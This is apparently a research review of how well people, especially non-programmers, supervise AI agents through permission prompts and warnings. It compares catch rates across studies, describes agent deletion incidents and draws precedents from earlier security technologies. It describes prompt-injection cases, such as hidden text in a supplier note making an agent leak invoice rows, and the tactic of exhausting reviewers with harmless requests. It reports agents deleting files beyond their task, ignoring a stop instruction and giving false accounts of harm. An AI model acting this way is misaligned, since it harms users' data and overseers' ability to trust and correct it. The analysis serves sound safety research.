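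After each task, the researchers asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable. An answer of "yes" or "unsure" counted as perceiving the attack. To count as identifying it, the participant also had to describe correctly how it worked. Among participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified one. These figures are for that group only, not for all 303 participants.

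A bookkeeper may not need to identify an attack to stop it. If a supplier's new bank details look odd, she can prevent the theft by phoning the supplier, even if she has never heard of prompt injection. But the 8.6% is a generous count even of the people who noticed something wrong, since it includes people who were unsure. It also doesn't show that anyone would have acted in time, because people were asked only after the task.

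Other participants got stronger warnings. Of those who saw a reminder beside every reply from the agent, 20.0% perceived an attack. Of those who got an alert that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious, 25.0% did. Alerts worked much better when the output was easy to check, raising the share from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters but only from 9.3% to 15% for email. People who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often trusted agents more afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

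Technical experts perceived attacks slightly less often than everyone else. With only the disclaimer, 6.8% of people with advanced IT or coding expertise perceived an attack, compared with 9.6% of the others. In one coding task, none of the experts did, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and assume it was done honestly.

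That could be right, but the overall gap is under three percentage points, between groups of 69 and 114 people, and the paper reports no significance test for it, so it could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that technical expertise didn't help. The experts were also experts in computing, so the result is little evidence of whether an accountant would notice a doctored invoice.

Li and colleagues think a "security mindset" of healthy scepticism and habitually questioning the agent matters more. People who perceived an attack had started with less trust in AI (3.68 out of 5, against 3.96) and were more likely to have had problems with it before. Participants who said they relied on their own judgment perceived 19.6% of attacks, compared with 14.1% for all participants.

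The researchers asked about judgment after each task. Someone who has spotted something strange will naturally say they used their own judgment, so the answer may be a result of noticing the attack as much as a cause. In another analysis, people's trust, vigilance and confidence before the study made almost no difference to whether they perceived attacks. Scepticism may still help, but these answers are weak evidence that it does.

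Among people who saw reminders or alerts and perceived an attack, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. They said this after the researchers had told them about the attacks, when most people would promise to be careful. Letting people practise on simulated attacks is still an appealing idea, but this study didn't test whether it changes their behaviour.

The paper's numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, but the main results table has groups of 183, 60 and 60. Another table lists 85 people who perceived an attack, or 28% of participants, far more than the other rates suggest. Some figures may count tasks while others count people. The broad finding that most people missed most attacks seems reliable, but the exact rates are much less so.

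### Why the catch rates don't form a ranking

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Number of permission prompts | Wording | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers, possibly all developers | Coding in a test environment | Varied, sometimes over 50; one was dangerous | A command | 13.6% refused |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | Supervising a simulated day | 18, including 7 for overreach | Plain description with any cost or recipient | 59.6% blocked |
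| Yan, automated review | 44 people from outside the software industry | The same day | 10, including 7 for overreach | The same | 53.9% blocked |
| Yan, users' own rules | 35 people from outside the software industry | The same day | 10.9 on average | The same | 39.6% blocked |
| Li and colleagues, disclaimer | Part of a group of 303, 39% of them in IT | Three tasks with a compromised agent | None | General warning at the start | 8.6% perceived, 2.7% identified |
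| Li and colleagues, reminder | Part of the same 303 | The same kind of tasks | None | Warning beside each reply | 20.0% perceived |
| Li and colleagues, alert | Part of the same 303 | The same kind of tasks | None, but alerts interrupted the work | Warning about suspicious output | 25.0% perceived |

The two groups did very different things, so the roughly fourfold gap between them doesn't show that people with no software background supervise agents better than professional testers. Yan's participants encountered overreach in more than a third of the actions, shortly after answering questions about it. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of safe ones, and had no reason to expect it.

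The measures also differ. Refusing a prompt stops an action, whereas Li and colleagues recorded whether people had noticed a problem by the end of a task. Their participants might have done much better if the email agent had asked, "Send these personal details to this address?"

People also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had reviewers label 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the "misses" in any experiment will be differences of opinion. This is a bigger problem for Yan's $12 insurance than for a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

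### What should a permission prompt say?

A permission prompt can be accurate but omit a fact the user needs to make the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from routine accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, without mentioning that it contains those rows.

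The auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks normal. A bookkeeper could read this prompt carefully and still approve it, because the problem is what the agent did several steps earlier.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests of this kind. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

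| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

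According to the consequence statement in the invoice case, the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and the agent would send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't identify this as a violation, so the user still has to compare it with her original instruction, which appears on the same screen.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising the same facts around a consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence version than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

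The study had only 20 unpaid volunteers per version and no preregistered analysis, so it needs repeating. Half the requests were malicious, which probably kept the volunteers alert. They also saw correct consequence statements, whereas a real system would sometimes get them wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could lead people to approve something harmful.

Yan's results suggest that plain wording isn't enough either. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" states the consequence about as clearly as possible, but 35% of the people who decided on every action still approved it. They had to compare the action with the day's goals themselves. Perhaps the better prompts work largely because they include the user's own instruction, which makes it obvious that the agent is about to do something else. Hossain and colleagues added the instruction and the log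 at the same time, so their study can't separate the effects of the two.

Current products often do the opposite of what these results suggest they should. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed how agents ask for approval. They found that the rarest requests, such as those to approve a whole plan or a set of edits, give users the most information, while the everyday prompt to approve a single command gives much less. By default, some products show "Allow this action?" with no context.

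The options in a permission prompt also matter, since "always allow" can cover far more than the user intended. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a prompt with narrower choices, such as always allowing searches within one folder, and had 16 people try both kinds of prompt. Participants granted the narrow standing permissions 3.5 times as often as the usual broad ones. Narrower choices might also have helped Yan's rule-writers, who had only one rule for all spending and one for all messages. But the 16-person study measured which permissions people chose, so it doesn't show that narrower options help people catch more harmful actions.

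### Expertise, wording or workload?

Of the three, technical expertise looks the least important. Experts did no better than others at noticing compromised agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, suggests something similar. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents weren't more careful about approvals. Those in safety-critical settings reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

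These are self-reports, and people who use agents heavily may hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Still, being good at checking code doesn't seem to make people careful with permission prompts. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that knowledge of the work itself could matter much more, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

A reviewer's workload probably affects how many harmful actions they catch. Turan compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second can be less safe because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to notice a dangerous one. Turan argues that safety is highest when the system refers only some actions. Attackers could exploit a reviewer's limited attention by sending a flood of harmless requests before a harmful one.

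The effects of workload and wording look about equally large, though they are hard to compare. In Anthropic's test, the odds of catching the dangerous command were roughly four times as high early in a session as after 50 prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the odds of refusing an unsafe request were roughly four times as high with the fullest prompt as with the plainest. The match is partly luck, because the two studies had different people reviewing different actions, and Anthropic may not have randomised the timing.

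Improving one could also make the other worse. If the bookkeeper's 60 invoices and dozen queries each produced one prompt, she would spend about 20 minutes on plain prompts or 40 minutes on prompts that state consequences, based on the median times in the wording study. She might well start skimming the longer prompts by the thirtieth, and much of their advantage could then disappear. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, too few to show whether this would happen.

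To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to vary all three in one experiment. They could recruit programmers and bookkeepers and give both groups coding and bookkeeping tasks, so that technical skill and knowledge of the work don't always go together. They would randomly assign each person to plain prompts or prompts that state consequences, and randomly place a single harmful request near the start of the session or after at least 50 harmless ones. The harmful request should be one that nearly everyone would call harmful on reflection. The session should also include some unusual but legitimate requests, to detect people who refuse anything unfamiliar.

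If each person saw one harmful request, a study of about 750 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 10% and 17%. Anthropic's test was larger. Testing whether clear wording keeps its advantage after 50 prompts would take roughly four times as many people, because it means comparing the size of the effect early and late. A vendor could recruit consenting participants from its own users and plant prompts that do nothing when approved.

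## How do people without technical training fare with agents at work?

People can be bad at catching an agent's harmful actions and still get a lot of useful work out of it. The best evidence that non-programmers get useful work from agents is Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, which covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People outside software succeeded almost as often as people who work in it. But Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the work afterward and didn't ask users whether they were happy with it. A model inferred each user's occupation, expertise and success from the transcripts, so the result depends on how accurate those inferences were.

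### How a model graded the sessions

The model inferred users' occupations from clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents they mentioned, like legal filings or a school curriculum. It assigned each occupation to one of 23 broad groups in the US government's job classification. Anthropic told it not to treat coding as evidence that someone was a programmer, so a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in a folder of contracts counts as a lawyer. In about 30% of sessions, the model found too little evidence to infer an occupation.

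The model rated each user's expertise only in the task at hand, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language therefore rates as a beginner. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce, and notices the unusual case the script gets wrong at month-end.

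To measure success, the model judged whether the user had fully or partly achieved their goal. A "verified success" also needed hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user saying explicitly that the result was right. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

By this strict measure, people in software occupations succeeded in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. Many of the other sessions also ended well but left no such evidence. In sessions that changed any code, software workers were at least partly successful 89% of the time and others 88%. The verified success rate in these sessions for each of the ten largest occupations was within seven percentage points of the rate for software workers, and the rate for managers was slightly higher than for software workers.

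Expertise in the task made a much bigger difference than occupation:

| Outcome | Novices at the task | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

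"Trouble" means signs in the transcript that something had gone wrong, such as an error, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. The rates come from comparing sessions of the same kind, month and subject, with similar estimated value, and they separate software workers from everyone else. Most of the benefit came in the step from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge of the task seems to be enough.

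### Why knowing the subject matters more than knowing code

An agent can write the Python, but it can't apply a firm's rule that a customer's deposit counts as income only once the work is done unless somebody tells it the rule or it finds the rule written down. The accountant in Anthropic's example knows the rule and what the result should look like, so she can tell when a script has gone wrong and describe what to change. A novice may see that something is off but not know what to ask for next, which is probably why novices so often give up.

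This is encouraging for non-technical teams, because most people are at least intermediate at their own jobs. It also fits with how often Claude Code users reject its plans.

The size of the effect is uncertain, though, partly because the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript. If a session went badly because of the agent's mistakes, the exchange might make the user look confused too, and the model might then rate them a novice. The failure would then have caused the low rating, rather than low expertise causing the failure, and comparing similar tasks wouldn't fix this.

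People who work like programmers are also more likely to leave evidence of verified success. A bookkeeper who checks the result against her ledger, finds it correct and closes the window leaves no record that she succeeded. So the true gap between programmers and others could be even smaller than four points. Anthropic similarly suggests that managers may score high because they are more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

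Abandonment is also hard to interpret. Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Such a session wastes the user's time but is often safe, because a novice who gives up before the agent has changed anything still has her records intact. An agent can just as easily make harmful mistakes in sessions where the user gets what she wanted.

### A session can succeed and still do harm

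The accountant might ask Claude Code for a script that matches bank payments to invoices every night and reports the exceptions. If the script passes its tests, the totals agree, and she says it's perfect, Anthropic's model would probably record a verified success.

The agent may still have saved the bank login in a plain text file in a shared folder. It may have used an account that can change the ledger when the script only needs to read it, or put the report where anyone in the company can open it. The accountant planned the task well, but these faults are in decisions about how to carry it out, and users leave about 80% of those decisions to the agent. Success in Anthropic's study depended largely on what the user knew about the task, but the accountant never sees many of the decisions that matter for security.

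Expertise might even leave more of these decisions unseen, because a user who explains the job well gives the agent more to do before she next checks its work. In expert sessions, each instruction led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words in novice sessions. Much of that difference reflects the kind of work experts do. After adjustment, each step up the expertise scale added only 9% more actions and 13% more output.

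Some faults show up in the books, where an accountant knows how to look for them. Others leave the books perfectly correct.

| What might be wrong | Can an accountant usually tell? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The total entered differs from the total on the invoices | Yes | Comparing the two |
| The script applies the wrong rule, such as counting deposits as income | Yes | Working through a few entries by hand |
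| It mishandles an exception, such as a credit note or an invoice in euros | Yes, if she thinks to try one | A few awkward cases from last year |
| Too many people can open the report | Sometimes | Finding and understanding the sharing settings |
| The agent's account can delete records it only needs to read | Rarely | An administrator's view of the account |
| The agent sent data to an outside service | Rarely | A log of its connections and someone who can read it |
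| Hidden text in an invoice changed what the agent did | Rarely | The full text the model received and a record of its actions |

This matters more when the agent makes software. Imagine a marketing assistant who has an agent build a web page where customers type in an order number to see their delivery details. The page works for customers looking up their own orders, but it also shows those details to anyone who types in somebody else's number, because nobody asked the agent to check who was looking. A programmer who has built such pages would test for this before publishing. The assistant may never have heard of the problem, and the page could expose customers' addresses for months without producing an error message. Preventing this would take a review by someone who knows web security, and the assistant would first have to know that her page needed one.

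Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file damage. Where they could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Most of those who never noticed were victims of silent password or key theft that security researchers had reported. The true share of unnoticed harm must be higher, since people can't report what nobody has found. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was clear, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

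People who know how to check a result don't always do it properly. In May 2025, a federal court in California considered a statement from an Anthropic data scientist serving as the company's expert in a copyright case. Anthropic's side had used Claude, as a chatbot rather than an agent, to format some citations. One came back with the right link, journal, page numbers and year but an invented title and the wrong authors.

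Anthropic said that a manual citation check missed an incorrect title in its expert's declaration. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert's Declaration* (2025) quotes the order, in which the judge found it unclear how a human checker could have missed a completely changed title. She struck out the paragraph that relied on the citation and wrote that the error damaged the credibility of the whole statement. An accountant with no technical knowledge could have caught the error by opening the link and comparing the titles, but how well such checks work depends on how carefully she does them.

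### What happens when people use an agent for the first time

Claude Code's users could at least install and start a programmers' tool. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an agent. The study tested two products aimed at the general public: OpenAI's Operator, which has since been built into ChatGPT, and Manus, which works on its own computer while the user watches.

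Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks and thought aloud while working. The researchers picked the tasks at random from three: planning a short holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Twenty participants used generative AI daily or almost daily, and 25 had at least a bachelor's degree, so these weren't people who struggle with computers in general.

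Most of them finished the tasks reasonably well and liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, the average for each combination of agent and task ranged from 69.2 to 90.6, and most fell in the range that researchers call good or excellent. But the participants also ran into five obstacles:

- They didn't know what the agents could do, and some hesitated to send a prompt for fear of setting off something long and useless.
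- The agents expected trust before earning it, for instance by asking for a Google login before showing any slides.
- The agents didn't adjust to how involved each person wanted to be, and people found it hard to steer them midway. One asked for "a pause button if it's going off the rails".
- They produced far more text than people could follow.
- They didn't recognise their own limits, and sometimes repeated a failed step over and over.

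Several of the problems participants had would make an agent hard to supervise. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one error in the agent's operation, and many of those using Operator didn't realise that anything had failed. Operator often froze without showing a message. People blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and the interviewer had to step in. One participant using Manus saw lines such as "clicking element" go by and couldn't tell whether they meant a fault or were just jargon.

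The agents also did familiar jobs with unfamiliar tools. Both sometimes made slides by writing web code, which surprised people who expected something like PowerPoint. One participant who saw the code lost confidence in the result. A user in that situation can judge the finished slides but can't judge the steps that produced them.

Participants did better when they knew the subject. One doubted a car hire price of $10 a day, and another noticed that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist. These catches are similar to the accountant's at month-end. Some participants also sensibly refused to give an agent their account details. A bookkeeper may not have that choice if her employer has already connected the agent to her mailbox.

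Shome and colleagues didn't compare programmers with other people, so the study can't show whether programmers have less trouble. Nobody attacked the agents either, and planning a holiday without booking it carries very little risk. The products date from 2025 and have changed a lot since, so I wouldn't rely on the error count. The combination of high satisfaction and poor understanding seems more likely to persist, because people have even less reason to learn how an agent works when it fails less often.

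### Five cases

In autumn 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In the message he came back to, quoted in NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, Claude reported the deletion and added that one reference to page 485 should be to page 484 and that it hadn't edited the notes yet.

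Baude recovered everything because Dropbox keeps old versions of files. He was well placed to judge whether page 485 should be page 484, but his knowledge of constitutional law didn't protect the files. Giving the agent a copy of the notes would have protected them, and anyone can copy a folder. He only needed to know that an agent with permission to edit files can often delete them too.

A similar accident in February 2026 came closer to a permanent loss. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. It asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, according to his posts quoted in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run a delete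 command on a folder it thought was separate and empty.

By Davidov's account, the photos disappeared in a different step from the one he had approved, so reading the permission prompt more carefully wouldn't have helped. The agent had deleted them through the command line, which bypassed the computer's bin. They were also gone from the current iCloud folders, because iCloud keeps files the same on every device and had already copied the changes. Apple's support staff pointed him to a feature that can restore deleted iCloud files for 30 days. Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos* reports that he was relieved the agent had admitted the mistake at once, since otherwise he might have missed the deadline.

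A separate backup would have made this a nuisance instead of an emergency. But somebody in the household would have had to know that synchronising files isn't the same as backing them up, which people often get wrong. Davidov may not be a typical non-technical user, because Landymore calls him a developer. But the files belonged to his wife, and the person who runs an agent in an office may also not be the one who loses the work.

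Landymore also mentions a business owner who was building software by describing it to an AI, which is called vibe coding. In summer 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted an important company database. Programmers normally prevent this by developing with a test copy of the database and blocking access to the live data. The owner would have had to know to ask for that separation, or Replit would have had to provide it automatically.

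Technical people have had the same kind of accident. Yan opens her study of permission rules with a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A test mailbox or a connection that could read mail but not delete it would have protected her inbox, but the researcher would have had to set that up herself, knowing that software doesn't enforce an instruction typed into a chat. A safety researcher is more likely than most people to know this, so the case suggests that knowledge isn't enough if applying it takes extra work every time.

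In the fifth case, in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files, during a routine backup. The agent had mistaken the directory for a temporary copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Running the agent in a container without access to that folder would have prevented the loss, and many developers know how to do this.

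Like the file-damage reports, these five cases show what can happen, but not how often. News reports probably also distort which harms seem common. All five cases involve deletion, which people tend to notice when they look for a file and can't find it. If an agent gives too many people access to a payroll folder, no files go missing, so the employee may never learn about it unless an administrator checks who can open the folder or a colleague mentions her salary.

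## Did expert safety habits spread to ordinary users of earlier technologies?

Skilled early users of email, smartphones and spreadsheets took precautions that mostly didn't spread to ordinary users. In some cases ordinary users became safer anyway, usually because a vendor changed the product so that they no longer needed the precaution.

### What diffusion theory predicts

The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the standard account of how new technologies spread in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. These percentages are a convention based on dividing up a bell curve. Innovators tend to understand complicated technology and can afford to lose money on something that fails. Later adopters usually wait until people they trust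 have tried it.

Geoffrey Moore, a marketing consultant, argued in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991) that technology companies often fail when they try to expand from early adopters to the early majority. Early adopters will put up with faults or build missing parts themselves to get a big advantage. The early majority want a finished product with support and training, and a recommendation from a business like their own. The 15-person heating company resembles the early majority, while a programmer who sets up a virtual machine for an agent resembles an early adopter. Claude for Small Business, with its ready-made workflows, is roughly the kind of product Moore would have recommended selling to the early majority.

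But a finished product can still be unsafe. Moore was writing about what people will buy, and an agent with far too much access to the accounts inbox can work perfectly for months. Rogers came closer to predicting this problem when he later discussed "preventive innovations", such as seat belts, which people adopt now to avoid a harm that might happen later. These spread slowly because their only benefit is that the harm doesn't happen. Backups and narrow permissions are preventive in this sense, whereas the agent is useful on the first day. So we should expect agents to spread through an office faster than the precautions do.

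Vendors and employers have tried to close this kind of gap between expert and ordinary users by teaching the safety habit, redesigning the choice users face, removing the choice, or having an administrator make it for everyone.

### Email encryption

Experts recommended encrypted email for decades, but almost nobody adopted it. Programs such as PGP, which appeared in 1991, scramble a message so that only its recipient can read it. Each user has a public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to her, and a private key, which decrypts them. To send a colleague an encrypted message, she first has to get the colleague's public key.

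*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested whether ordinary email users could sign and encrypt their messages. Twelve people each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a signed, encrypted copy of a secret itinerary to five team members. All were experienced with email and some were programmers, but none could explain beforehand how public and private keys differ. Only four succeeded. Seven encrypted the message with their own public key, at least at first, so their teammates couldn't read it. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to think the program had encrypted it automatically.

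This version of PGP had clear buttons and icons, so an ugly interface wasn't the cause. Whitten and Tygar argued that security software has to meet a higher standard than other software. Its users have to know that they need to do something, work out how to do it, avoid dangerous mistakes and be comfortable enough to keep using it.

Sixteen years later, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, gave ten pairs of students a newer encryption tool that worked inside Gmail. Only one pair succeeded, after 45 minutes, and it was the only pair with someone who had already learned about public-key cryptography. One participant sent a friend his private key and its password, which would let the friend decrypt messages meant only for him. Another said that in real life they would have given up after five minutes and phoned instead.

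Ruoti and colleagues recommended built-in tutorials and a simple explanation of keys. But explanations may help less than hoped. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested explanations of a different technology, a protected area inside a computer's processor, on 966 people. Participants generally answered questions correctly when the text stated the answer, but struggled when they had to work it out. Understanding the protection better also made little difference to their willingness to use products that had it.

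Even people who have set up email encryption rarely use it. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) examined the email of 37,089 users at a large university. Only 5.46% had ever used either of the two main systems for encrypting and signing email, and users encrypted 0.06% of all messages. Those who had set up the more popular system and already exchanged the necessary certificates still encrypted an average of only 3.36% of messages. They somewhat resemble the programmers who know how to run an agent in a container but often don't.

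Encrypting email is much easier when an organization manages it centrally. According to OSU's *Sending an Encrypted Email*, staff at the American university type "osusecure" in the subject line and the university's service encrypts the message, so nobody has to manage a key. Staff still have to remember the word, keep confidential details out of the subject line, which stays readable, and trust the service with the contents.

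In 2016, WhatsApp turned on encryption by default for more than a billion people, so they no longer had to choose it. Most have probably never heard of a public key, and they rely on WhatsApp to supply the right ones. Encryption reached the public without the experts' habit of managing keys.

### Permission screens and browser warnings

On early Android phones, users saw a list of permissions before installing an app and could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and interviewed 25 others, whom they also watched choosing and installing apps. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions, and 42% of the interviewees didn't know the list existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

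Poor wording was part of the problem. The permission to make phone calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Of the people asked about this permission, 35% knew that it let an app make calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card.

Repeated warnings probably did more harm. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning, and three participants volunteered that they used to read the warnings but had stopped. Another had worried about apps tracking her location but gradually stopped caring because so many requested it. People who cared about privacy were more likely to check permissions, but even among the survey respondents with the strongest views on privacy, only 40.5% said they had done so the last time they installed an app.

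Felt and colleagues did think the fifth of users who understood permissions could protect the others by writing reviews. Of the 25 people they interviewed, 22 read reviews before installing an app, and six had learned about permissions from a user review or a news article. Readers could benefit from such reviews without learning anything technical. Reviews might also work for an agent's connectors and add-ons, because many firms use the same ones, but they wouldn't work for an allow rule that one bookkeeper wrote for her own inbox.

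In 2015, Google changed Android so that apps ask for sensitive permissions when they need them, and users can refuse one and still keep the app.

Browser warnings worked much better than Android's list. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software or fake sites in Firefox, and a quarter in Chrome. They continued past more of the warnings about faulty security certificates, a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

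People do heed some warnings, such as those about malicious software. Most users rarely see these warnings, which cover the page, and they usually lose little by turning back. Certificate warnings often appear because the site's operator made a harmless mistake, so people learn that clicking past them is usually fine. An agent's permission prompts are more like certificate warnings and Android's permission list, because nearly all of them concern harmless actions.

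Technical skill didn't reliably help here either. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35% of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 9% for Windows users. But they clicked through 14% of Chrome's warnings about malicious software, compared with 24% for Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled people may be more willing to take risks. Some may also have had good reason to think a warning was wrong.

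Google's researchers then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to steer people towards the safe option (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They failed to make the warning easy to understand, but nearly 30% more users chose to stay safe. This is hopeful for people who will never become experts, but it was possible only because Google knew which option it wanted them to choose. When an agent asks to send a file to an auditor, the right answer depends on what is in the file.

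### Office macros

Office workers use macros, small programs stored inside documents, to automate repetitive jobs in Word or Excel. Attackers emailed documents containing malicious macros and persuaded people to run them. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites a report by the security company Expel on incidents in early 2022 that could have led to ransomware. In 82% of them, attackers got in with a macro-enabled Word document or a zipped script.

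As Arntz points out in *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps*, administrators have been able to block macros in files from the internet since Office 2013. But the block was off by default. Turning it on was easy in theory but not in practice for small businesses and home users, according to Naked Security's *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again*. So the people with the least technical help were probably the least likely to be protected.

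In 2022 Microsoft made Office block macros by default, for all users, in files that Windows has marked as coming from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, the user sees a banner saying that the source is untrusted, with a button that leads to information about the risk. Users can still run the macro by opening the file's properties and ticking "Unblock", so the change made it harder, but not impossible, to run an untrusted macro.

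Blocking Office macros from the web by default disrupted businesses that receive useful macros from outside. Microsoft withdrew the change in response to feedback, then brought it back from 27 July, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, the security company counted just under 70 campaigns using the main type of macro in October and just over 21 in June.

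These figures don't show how well the block itself worked. Microsoft announced its changes in October 2021 and February 2022 but only began rolling them out in 2022, so part of the fall came before many users had the new default. Proofpoint attributes the fall to the announcements, which is plausible because criminals plan ahead. The figures also count campaigns rather than victims, and a campaign can have anywhere from zero to thousands of victims.

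Many attackers switched to hiding malicious programs in Windows shortcuts or in container files, which hold other files and could get around the block. Use of these file types rose by nearly 175% over the same period, and at least ten groups began using shortcuts after February 2022, according to Security Affairs' *Threat actors use new attack techniques after Microsoft blocked macros by default*. Information Security Buzz reports a 1,675% rise for shortcuts alone, which suggests that very few attackers had used them before.

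The change also made some training out of date. A researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* notes that firms had taught staff to watch for macros and now had to teach them about other kinds of file. Still, the default gave a small business much the same protection as a bank with a good IT department, with no action needed from anyone at the small business.

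### Two-step login

Two-step login requires something besides a password, such as a code or a tap on the user's phone, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Google began offering it to ordinary users in 2011. In January 2018, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it.

Google then began turning on two-step verification automatically, and by February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people. It reported that half as many of their accounts were being compromised as before. This is Google's own figure, and the company started with accounts that already had a suitable backup method, such as a phone number. People without one might have gained less and been more likely to lock themselves out. Even so, a few months of automatic enrolment seem to have reached far more people than years of advice would have.

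Two-step login is a safe default, but it didn't get rid of approval fatigue, because users still have to refuse login requests they didn't make. In September 2022 an attacker who had a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in to Uber's systems. By Uber's account, each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets may be the closest precedent for an agent that does the accounts. Since 1979, they have let people who aren't programmers write what are in effect small programs, usually without the testing and review that programmers use. *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, which Ray Panko of the University of Hawaii first published in 1998 and later updated, collects audits of spreadsheets in real use. In the audits since 1995, about nine in ten spreadsheets contained at least one error. Many errors did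 little harm, and auditors disagreed about what to count as an error. But even after decades of everyday use, most people clearly hadn't learned to test their work the way programmers do.

Checking work in groups, as programmers do, helped spreadsheet users when somebody organised it. In an experiment Panko published in 1999, 60 students searched for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. Group checking takes three people's time, however, and still misses about one error in six.

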